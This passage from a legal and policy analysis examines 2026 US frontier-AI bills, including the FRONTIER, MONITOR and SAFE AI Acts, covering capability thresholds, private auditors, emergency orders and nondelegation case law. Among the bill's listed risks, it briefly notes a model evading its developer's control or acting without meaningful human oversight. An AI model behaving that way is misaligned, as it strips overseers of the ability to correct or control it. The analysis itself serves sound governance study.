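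CSIS sees an emerging consensus in favour of published safety frameworks, despite the federal government's opposition to state AI laws. So far, the consensus is also that developers should choose their own capability thresholds.

### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (GAAIA). The draft was 269 pages long, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, and covered much more than dangerous models.

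GAAIA would have given the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI exists by decision of a Commerce Secretary (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026)), and a later Secretary could close it. The draft would have established it by statute under a director appointed by the Secretary (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). CAISI would also have licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private auditors that would assess the largest developers.

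*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the draft, compares these assessments to independent crash tests. It stresses that CAISI, the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts would together decide how much risk was acceptable. Under the draft, companies would have lost that decision, which SB 53 leaves to them.

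The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. This was its most disputed feature. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called GAAIA the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law.

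### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the frontier AI part of GAAIA as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill gives most of the work to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and does not mention CAISI.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers with models above 10²⁶ operations by size, using their figures for the previous 36 months:

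| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main extra duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a framework and hire an auditor to check compliance with it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire an IVO to judge whether the framework is good enough |

Only the IVO must assess whether a developer's capability thresholds are sensible. A company with $4 billion in revenue would not need an IVO, even if its model were as dangerous as any on the market.

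The bill makes the compute threshold much harder to change than the capability thresholds. To change 10²⁶, the Under Secretary would have to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, and the change could take effect no sooner than 180 days later. The Under Secretary would also have to review the figure every two years and publish the result. The bill requires the official to take more efficient training into account, which would be a reason to lower the threshold, but it only allows increases. A developer could raise its own capability threshold from 20% to 50% without anyone's approval. If the change was significant, the developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days afterwards.

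The bill appears not to let the Under Secretary impose a common capability threshold. It requires rules within 180 days on the minimum contents of a framework, and those rules must address the developer's risk thresholds. An official might read this as permission to require strong safeguards once a model scores, say, 20% on a particular hacking test. But the bill refers to thresholds "utilized by such developer", which suggests that the developer chooses them and the official may only ask for them in writing. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports this narrower reading by describing the rulemaking power as "narrow".

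### How much risk the auditor may accept

An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is.

Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $30 billion of benefits and thinks it has a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the auditor puts the chance at 5%, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails. Competent auditors could easily disagree by that much. (These figures, like those in the next paragraph, are invented.)

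On this reading, the law also accepts more danger as the benefits rise. A model worth $100 billion to the public could carry almost a 10% chance of the same disaster and still pass. The bill does not limit the probability of catastrophe, and it doesn't specify how to value a life or whether benefits to customers can make up for risks to people who never use the model. GAAIA's supporters wanted the government to answer such questions, but under the FRONTIER Act an IVO would answer many of them each time it assessed a developer.

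The Under Secretary would have some control over the answers. An IVO would have to submit a plan with its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods, and would get a licence only if the Under Secretary found every element adequate. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete or if models the IVO had verified turned out to be too dangerous. But two IVOs with different tests could both get licences, and a developer could then choose between them.

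The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this design for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute and letting specialists update them. This argument applies better to the choice of test than to the choice of acceptable risk, because new benchmarks are not a reason to change how many deaths the public should risk for a given benefit.

An IVO would report at least every six months. If it found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill lists penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations such as failing to hire an IVO or refusing it access. It lists none for rejecting the IVO's advice, although the Under Secretary's rules could make corrective action mandatory in some circumstances. A bad report would not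 by itself stop a release, though it would embarrass the developer and might help someone who later sued the company.

### Emergency orders as a threshold

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Deliberately breaking such an order could lead to ten years in prison.

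The word "imminent" restricts this power less than it seems to. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident of certain kinds, to harm on the same scale as in SB 53. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", so a model that creates a material risk today would seem to qualify even if the disaster might be years away. That could cover many of the models the bill is about, so the Secretary would in practice decide how capable a model could be before the government stopped it.

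The Secretary would not need a test result. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, the Secretary would have to apply them before making a formal finding, but the bill does not require it to publish any. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order, without a technical assessment, that would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington.

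These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Claude Fable 5 on that basis. It might still have used them for another reason, such as keeping the technology from a foreign rival.

### The bills of December 2026

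By December, Congress was considering three stronger proposals. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have barred states from adding new requirements that developers disclose their thresholds, undergo audits or report incidents. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a draft that would have overridden state AI laws.

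Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It keeps the IVOs and has no binding federal safety standards, so it would still leave much of the choice of capability thresholds outside the government. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and IVOs would do the testing. Three months earlier, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

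A licensing law needs a capability threshold more than a disclosure law does, because officials must approve or refuse each model. They will develop some way to decide even if the statute doesn't require one. The first few approvals would show developers roughly how capable a model could be and still be approved, provided the government published its reasons.

The SAFE AI Act would move the most decisions into government. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs objects in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,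 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that at present "the companies write their own rules".

The draft also contains a new kind of threshold. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. A limit on growth needs a scale that works at every level of ability, which ordinary benchmarks don't provide. If a model's score on a hacking test rises from 40% to 80% and its successor scores 99%, the second gain looks smaller, but the test may have too few difficult tasks to measure it fully. CAISI might find it easier to limit inputs, such as computation or the share of research that AI does without human review.

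The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a narrower bill that could supply some of the data. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have federal evaluators test whether a model can do AI research on its own, and let them ask developers for internal figures on how much of that research AI does. Congress would name the capability to test and leave the test itself to CAISI. Because the bill is about monitoring, CAISI could do this work without a passing score.

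An older proposal keeps more of the decision in Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The department could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, which goes through both chambers and to the president like an ordinary bill.

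Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition would fail if Congress did not act, which is the usual outcome, whereas EU delegated acts take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The department's power would be closer to that of California's Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations.

The bill doesn't set a score at which a system fails, either. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the test results would inform later standards and licensing procedures. The Energy Department would also have to develop options for government oversight, including nationalisation, if testing suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely to arise.

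### The instruments side by side

Entries in the table refer to capability thresholds unless they mention compute. A dash means the point is unclear from Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the December bills or from the published summaries of GAAIA.

| Instrument | Who chooses test and score | Who must approve a change | Deadline | Public or secret | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
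| Executive Order 14409 | NSA director, after consultation | Nobody outside the executive branch | 1 August 2026 | Classified tests | In force, voluntary for developers |
| SB 53 (California) | Developer | Nobody; legislature for compute | Yearly recommendations from 1 January 2027 | Published framework, with redactions | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Developer, subject to some state rules | Nobody; legislature for compute | 1 January 2027 | Published framework, with redactions | Enacted, not yet in effect |
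| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer | Nobody; legislature for compute | Audits from 2028 | Published framework, with redactions | Enacted, not yet in effect |
| GAAIA | CAISI sets acceptable risk, IVOs assess | — | — | — | Discussion draft from June |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Developer sets thresholds, IVO proposes its own tests | Nobody for the developer's thresholds; Under Secretary for IVO plans and compute | Rules within 180 days of enactment | Published reports, with redactions | In House committee |
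| FRONTIER Act, revised | No binding federal standard; IVOs assess | — | — | — | Proposed by Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs test, government approves release | — | Approval before each release | — | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | — | Most measures 18 months after enactment | — | Discussion draft |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department tests, no passing score | Congress, for the definition of covered systems | 90 days after enactment to start testing | Classified tests | Introduced in 2025 |

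To see the differences, suppose a very large developer has built a model that breaks into a well-defended network in 20% of attempts, and the developer's own framework requires strong safeguards only when the success rate reaches 50%.

Under SB 53, the developer could release the model with weaker safeguards as long as it followed its framework. The NSA could find that the model met its classified threshold, but this finding would create no legal duty. Under the July FRONTIER Act, an IVO could report that 50% was too lenient. If the developer disagreed, the model would still go on sale unless the Secretary issued an emergency order. Under the MONITOR Act, the developer would have to wait for approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could set its own standard at 10%, which would replace the developer's 50%.

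The designs also differ in what happens when the government does nothing. An overworked or timid Commerce Department would let dangerous models through under the July FRONTIER Act. Under the MONITOR Act, it would hold up every new model, including safe ones, unless the law made approval automatic after a set time. Congress therefore chooses which mistake to risk when it decides who has to act, before anyone picks a test.

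### Staff and money

All of these designs rely on public officials who understand AI. CAISI received $15 million in its most recent budget, and GAAIA would have authorised $100 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026). The office's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* gives the period as 2027 to 2029. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought $100 million would comfortably cover CAISI's expected costs. GAAIA would also have let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal civil service scale.

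If an expert costs $300,000 a year including equipment and overheads (an invented figure), $15 million pays for 50 people and $100 million for about 330. Authorising money doesn't provide it, so Congress would still have to appropriate it in a separate law.

The July FRONTIER Act no longer authorises funds, and it gives its implementing office no special power to hire. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions section. The Under Secretary could charge developers fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them, so the fees could not pay for licensing IVOs or studying emergencies. The post also notes that the Secretary alone would appoint this official, while the president appoints every other Under Secretary of Commerce with Senate confirmation.

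The office would nevertheless have 180 days to write three sets of rules. The post expresses doubt that a new office could manage this, and adds that CAISI had recently lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano. Hiring IVOs would move much of the testing cost to developers, but the government would still need experts. To find every element of an IVO's plan adequate, officials would need to know enough about hacking tests to recognise a bad one.

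A delay in licensing the first IVO could also postpone the whole IVO system. If the July bill had become law on 1 January 2027, the rules would have been due on 30 June of that year. But the bill sets no deadline for licensing the first IVO, and very large developers would have had a year after that licence to hire one. If the Under Secretary had issued the first licence in October 2027, developers could have waited until October 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not have arrived until April 2029. If the office never licensed an IVO with room for clients, the duty to hire one would never begin.

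The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same problem about OpenAI's proposed federal framework. It argues that a requirement to test models before release binds only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with the releases. It also questions whether the country needs a new industry of private assessors for only about five frontier labs, since government testers might be faster and more independent.

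This suggestion is financially plausible. Placing ten government evaluators at each of five companies, at $300,000 per person, would cost $15 million, which is all of CAISI's current funding but only 15% of the $100 million in GAAIA. The SAFE AI Act would need these evaluators most, because it would have the government do the testing itself. Recruiting them might be harder than funding them, because the companies they would inspect can pay far more.

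If the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its measures would begin in July 2028. The delay would give CAISI a chance to hire, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, so for those 18 months the Secretary's judgement about individual models would be the main federal threshold.

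Any of the bills would first have to pass. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but a bill would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

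## May Congress leave the threshold to a federal agency?

Congress can almost certainly leave the threshold to a federal agency, as long as the statute tells the agency what to aim for. The Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long held that Congress can't pass that power on, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine. But a statute may leave officials to "fill up the details", as Chief Justice John Marshall put it in 1825, and the Court has rarely found that Congress left too much. The doctrine governs what Congress could hand to the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act and its rivals. It doesn't govern the NSA's classified threshold, because there the president is instructing his own officials and Congress has delegated nothing.

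### How much guidance is enough

The modern test comes from J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928), a case about tariffs. In 1922 Congress let the president adjust tariffs to make up for differences in production costs between the United States and its competitors. President Coolidge raised the duty on a chemical, barium dioxide, from four cents a pound to six, and an importer sued. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. Congress had specified which costs to compare and what to do about the difference.

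In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act. One let the president ban interstate shipments of oil pumped above state quotas, but gave no guidance on when he should do so (Panama Refining v. Ryan). The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the general goal of economic recovery (Schechter Poultry v. United States).

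*Vindicating the Nondelegation Doctrine* (Whittingham, 2025) reports that, as of 2025, these were still the only federal statutes the Court had struck down on this ground. It cites two scholars who noticed that every few years an appeals court finds an unlawful delegation and the Supreme Court then reverses the decision.

The Supreme Court again upheld a delegation in FCC v. Consumers' Research, decided by six votes to three in June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set neither a rate nor a cap. Since the late 1990s, the rate has risen from 4% to 37% of the companies' interstate and international revenue, though that revenue has also shrunk.

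In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy an agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case explains. The statute said that contributions must be "sufficient" to support universal service. Kagan saw no need for a number, and she read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, meaning that the FCC may not raise less than the programme needs, or more.

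Two justices in the majority wrote separate opinions. Ketanji Brown Jackson questioned whether the separate doctrine on private delegates has any basis. Brett Kavanaugh worried about independent agencies, whose heads the president can't freely dismiss, and suggested a stricter test for them. His concern wouldn't affect the AI bills much, because they give power to the Commerce Department, and the president can dismiss its Secretary at will.

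### Clean air and benzene

The closest precedent for a capability threshold is a court case about smog. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common pollutants to levels "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In 1997 the EPA set a limit for ozone of 0.08 parts per million. Trucking companies sued, and an appeals court agreed that the agency had no principle for choosing that figure. Ozone may harm some people at any level above zero, so the EPA could have defended a slightly higher or lower limit equally well.

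The Supreme Court reversed this ruling without dissent in Whitman v. American Trucking (2001). Justice Antonin Scalia read "requisite" to mean sufficient but not more than necessary, and held that this was enough guidance. Congress doesn't have to specify "how much [of the regulated harm] is too much".

Hacking ability also increases gradually, with no natural point at which it becomes dangerous. If Congress told the Commerce Department to require the safeguards "requisite to protect the public from catastrophic cyberattacks", the department would have to choose a threshold, such as a 20% or a 50% success rate on some test. Under Whitman, Congress could leave that choice to the department. The EPA had far better evidence about ozone than anyone has about AI, but the doctrine concerns what Congress wrote. Limited evidence would matter more in a lawsuit that challenged the department's rule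 as unreasonable.

Scalia added that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. It need not tell the EPA how to define "country elevators", a type of grain storage facility exempt from one regulation, but it must give "substantial guidance" on air standards that affect the whole economy. An AI threshold would directly bind only a few companies, though many others use their models.

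In the Benzene case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a rule issued under a vaguer safety statute. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1 in workplace air. The statute called for standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. Four justices read this to mean that the agency must first show a significant risk, partly because a looser reading might have been an unconstitutional delegation. Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote against the rule. He would have struck down part of the statute because, in his view, Congress had avoided the hard choice between workers' lives and industry's costs.

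Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the four, said that a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a glass of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from breathing petrol fumes significant. The 0.01% increase in risk that Koessler and colleagues use as an example for AI falls in the millionfold gap between those figures, so a "significant risk" requirement wouldn't settle whether to allow it.

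Stevens also required the agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. A court that read an AI statute the same way could stop officials from acting on a 10% chance that a model is over the threshold, even if missing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as a needless delay. If Congress wants officials to act on a probability below 50%, it should write that into the law.

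### Is a dangerous capability a fact?

Under an older line of cases, Congress may make a law take effect when the executive finds that a specified event has happened. In The Brig Aurora (1813), the Court upheld a statute that revived a ban on trade with whichever of Britain or France the president found was still interfering with American shipping. In Field v. Clark (1892), it upheld a law that ended duty-free imports of sugar and coffee from countries whose tariffs the president considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". The Court reasoned that Congress had made the law and the president only determined that the event triggering it had occurred.

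An agency's conclusion that a model has a capability is a finding of fact only if Congress defines the capability precisely enough. Suppose the statute covers any model that can break into a specified network in at least half its attempts, with a budget of $10,000 and its safeguards off. Two competent testers should get the same result within the margin of error. If the statute instead covers models with "dangerous cyber capabilities", the agency must also decide how much danger is tolerable.

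Field v. Clark suggests that even the vague version might be upheld, since deciding that a tariff is "unreasonable" also takes judgement. The precise version is safer in court but would soon be out of date unless Congress let the agency update the target network.

### The FRONTIER Act's wording

Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license auditors only if their plans ensured "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $30 billion of benefits could therefore carry an almost 3% chance of a $1 trillion disaster.

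This delegation should satisfy the test in Consumers' Research. The general policy is to reduce catastrophic risk until the benefits justify the remaining risk, and the boundaries are fairly tight. The risk must come from a frontier model and involve a disaster on the scale that SB 53 targets. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The bill excludes risks from information that is already public.

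The bill's word "adequate" resembles "sufficient" in the telephone statute and "requisite" in the Clean Air Act. If courts read it as setting a maximum as well as a minimum, the Under Secretary probably couldn't reject an auditor's plan just for accepting a 2% risk in the example above. The bill gives more guidance than the Clean Air Act in one respect, since it names both things the official must weigh. The power it delegates is also modest, because an auditor's bad report wouldn't by itself stop a release.

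The power to raise the compute threshold is even easier to defend, because Congress would set the starting figure and allow only increases. Congress would also tell the Under Secretary to choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest.

Trahan's revised bill may word this differently. Her office released a summary on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

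### The case that it fails

Some justices want a stricter test, and Justice Neil Gorsuch set one out in Gundy v. United States (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register, but left the attorney general to specify how this applied to about half a million people convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld the statute five to three. Kagan, writing for four justices, read it as requiring the attorney general to register all of these earlier offenders as soon as feasible. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote but said he would reconsider the doctrine if a majority were willing.

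Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. He would let Congress leave details and fact-finding to the executive, provided that Congress itself makes the policy judgements that govern private conduct.

The FRONTIER Act leaves open some large policy judgements, including how much a life is worth and whose benefits count, and no test of a model can settle either. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model would bring $15 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing 100,000 deaths, or 1,000 expected deaths. If an official values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model is acceptable, but at $20 million a life the loss is $20 billion and it isn't. On Gorsuch's approach, Congress has to make these policy judgements.

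A defender of the bill could reply that Congress would have made the most important judgement by deciding that benefits can justify some catastrophic risk. The dissenters in Gundy objected that the statute gave the attorney general no policy at all on past offenders. Congress could also easily improve the bill by setting a value for a life or excluding some kinds of benefit.

The stricter test doesn't seem to have enough votes. In Consumers' Research (2025), only Thomas and Alito joined Gorsuch's dissent. As Whittingham points out, Roberts had joined the dissent in Gundy but now signed Kagan's opinion without noting any hesitation. Kavanaugh, who had once written that Gorsuch's analysis might deserve further consideration, signed it too. Part of the 2025 dissent rested on the claim that Congress must set tax rates itself, which wouldn't help a developer challenging a safety rule. Gorsuch's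 other complaint, that "universal service" was too vague to limit the FCC, would apply more easily to "acceptable levels".

### Prison and the power to halt a model

Wilfully breaking one of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would be punishable by up to ten years in prison, the same maximum that Herman Gundy faced for failing to register. The Court has allowed criminal penalties for breaking an agency's rules since at least United States v. Grimaud (1911), a case about grazing sheep in a forest reserve without a permit. Congress has to create the crime and set the punishment, and the bill does both.

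The emergency power closely resembles one that the Supreme Court unanimously upheld in Touby v. United States (1991). Congress had let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug when this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", and making the drug then became a crime. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give an agency more specific guidance when breaking the agency's rules is a crime, because this statute was specific enough either way. The attorney general had to consider how people were abusing the drug and what risk it posed to public health, and the ban could last no more than 18 months.

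The emergency power in the July bill has similar limits. The Secretary of Commerce must find an "imminent catastrophic risk" and give written reasons before making a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary must also lift an order once the risk has passed. Because the bill requires a finding, it is easier to defend in court than the oil law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935.

But the Secretary can renew the order any number of times, and this part of the bill doesn't mention benefits. The Secretary "may" act, with no guidance on when to leave a risky model alone. If two developers had equally dangerous models, the Secretary could halt only one. Courts usually tolerate this kind of discretion in enforcement, but a power to shut down a company's main product needs more guidance than a power to license auditors. Congress could require the Secretary to weigh the harm an order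 would do, including to people who use the model to defend networks.

The bill's limits on judicial review look more vulnerable than the delegation. Except on constitutional grounds, courts may not review a provisional order until a final order follows. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days without a final order, a court might never examine the evidence for it, yet someone could go to prison for having broken it. The developer could demand a hearing, but the Commerce Department would run it. In Touby, by contrast, the Court noted that a defendant could challenge the drug ban at trial. A developer's lawyers would probably argue that the bill denies due process, and Congress could remove the problem by letting defendants challenge a provisional order at trial.

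### National security and the decisions since 2025

The government would probably defend any AI threshold as a matter of national security. Justices Kavanaugh and Gorsuch both indicated in 2025 that delegations raise fewer problems where the president has constitutional powers of his own, as in foreign affairs. The Court upheld such a delegation in United States v. Curtiss-Wright (1936), a year after striking down two others. The law let the president ban arms sales to countries at war in South America if he found that a ban might help restore peace.

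In February 2026, the Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency-powers statute President Trump had used to impose worldwide tariffs didn't authorise them. The Court therefore had no need to strike down any of the statute. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*, had suggested that the challengers would have a better chance if they argued about the statute's meaning. Opponents of an AI threshold could well argue about the meaning of the statute behind it too.

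Thomas dissented, arguing that the nondelegation doctrine covers only rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property, and that importing goods is a privilege that Congress may let the president control. On that view, export controls on a model like Claude Fable 5 might be easier to defend than an order barring its developer from running it domestically.

The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would give officials more power, so they need more careful wording. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. If the final text didn't state the oversight's purpose, a court might struggle to identify the limits on CAISI's authority. Borrowing the phrase "requisite to protect" from the Clean Air Act would help.

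Even a failed challenge could cause a long delay. The July bill sends most lawsuits over emergency orders to courts in Washington but lets other federal courts hear constitutional claims. A developer in Texas could probably sue there, within the jurisdiction of the appeals court that ruled against the FCC in July 2024. The Supreme Court took 11 months to reverse that ruling, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

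A successful challenge might leave less regulation than before the law passed. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace the laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal version that "might not survive review". The July text doesn't say what happens to the rest of the act if a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually keep the parts that can stand alone, so a judge could strike down the federal audits but keep the ban on new state audits. The three December proposals avoid this danger because they don't displace stronger state laws.

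## May private auditors and standards bodies set binding thresholds in the United States?

Private auditors and committees of engineers don't answer to the president or to voters, so American courts are warier of letting them use government power than of letting an official like the Commerce Secretary use it. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private bodies may help a public authority only if it supervises them and keeps the final decision. The doctrine matters for the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act because both rely on licensed private auditors (IVOs).

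### Coal, telephones and the agency's say-so

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two coal cases. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives agree on wages and hours that also bound smaller mines. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it let private businesses regulate their competitors, and held that it denied the smaller producers due process.

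An AI law that let the five biggest developers vote on a capability threshold for the whole industry would have the same defect. The July FRONTIER Act largely avoids it by having each developer choose thresholds for its own models, so no company sets binding thresholds for another.

Congress soon rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. In Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940), the Court upheld this version because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

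The Court applied the same test in the private-delegation part of FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). A private non-profit company runs the FCC's telephone subsidy fund. It forecasts the fund's expenses and the carriers' revenue, and the FCC uses those forecasts to set the rate that carriers pay. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamps the figures. Under the FCC's rules, the forecasts even count as approved if the agency does nothing for 14 days. The Court replied that the agency's "say-so" is enough, however readily given, as long as nothing the private body recommends takes effect without it.

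An official who approved every auditor's recommendation might therefore satisfy the doctrine. But the Court also noted that the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and lets it make no policy, since the company is "just doing arithmetic". An auditor who decides whether a model's benefits justify a 1% chance of catastrophe is making a policy judgment.

### The fight over horse racing

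Appeals courts have disagreed, in a dispute over horseracing, about how much government supervision a private rule-maker needs. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views.

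The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in 2022 that this made the private body superior to the agency. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, now agree that the amendment made the Authority's rule-writing lawful.

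The Fifth and Sixth Circuits still disagree about enforcement. The Supreme Court sent the cases back in June 2025 to be reconsidered in light of *Consumers' Research*, and neither court changed its position. The Sixth Circuit again upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (Sutton, 2025). The Fifth Circuit struck down the law's enforcement powers in June 2026 in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026).

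The Authority and its private contractor can investigate, issue subpoenas, search stables and impose fines without asking the FTC. The Authority can also sue in federal court. The FTC can review a fine afterwards, but the fine takes effect at once unless the FTC or its administrative judge suspends it. In one case, a vet forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. The Authority's investigators searched it, fined the vet $5,000 and imposed a 14-month ban, and the FTC declined to review the case.

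Reviews of this kind have been rare. According to SCOTUSblog, Texas told the Supreme Court in 2024 that the Authority had issued over 2,000 track-safety rulings and taken more than 375 doping actions, while an administrative judge had reviewed the sanctions in 13 cases. That is fewer than one in 180, though many of the people involved may have had no reason to appeal.

The Sixth Circuit thought it was enough that a government judge, and potentially the FTC, can review any sanction. It added that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before acting. The possibility of such a rule helped defeat the challenge, because the challengers wanted the whole law struck down and so had to show that no application of it could be valid.

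Duncan answered that an agency can't use a rule to rearrange powers that Congress divided in the statute. The FTC also reviews a fine too late to supervise the search that led to it, and if the owner settles, the case may never reach the FTC. The opinion contrasts the Authority with FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors or take away its role, and the FTC has none of these powers over the Authority.

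Parties from both cases have asked the Supreme Court for review, and the federal government wants it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) listed two petitions from the Fifth Circuit and one from the Sixth, and the Congressional Research Service reported that they were still pending on 8 September. Unless the justices resolve the conflict, an AI auditor with similar powers could be lawful in Ohio but unlawful in Texas. Congress can reduce the risk by writing the agency's control over auditors into the statute instead of leaving the agency to create it later.

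### Turning a private standard into federal law

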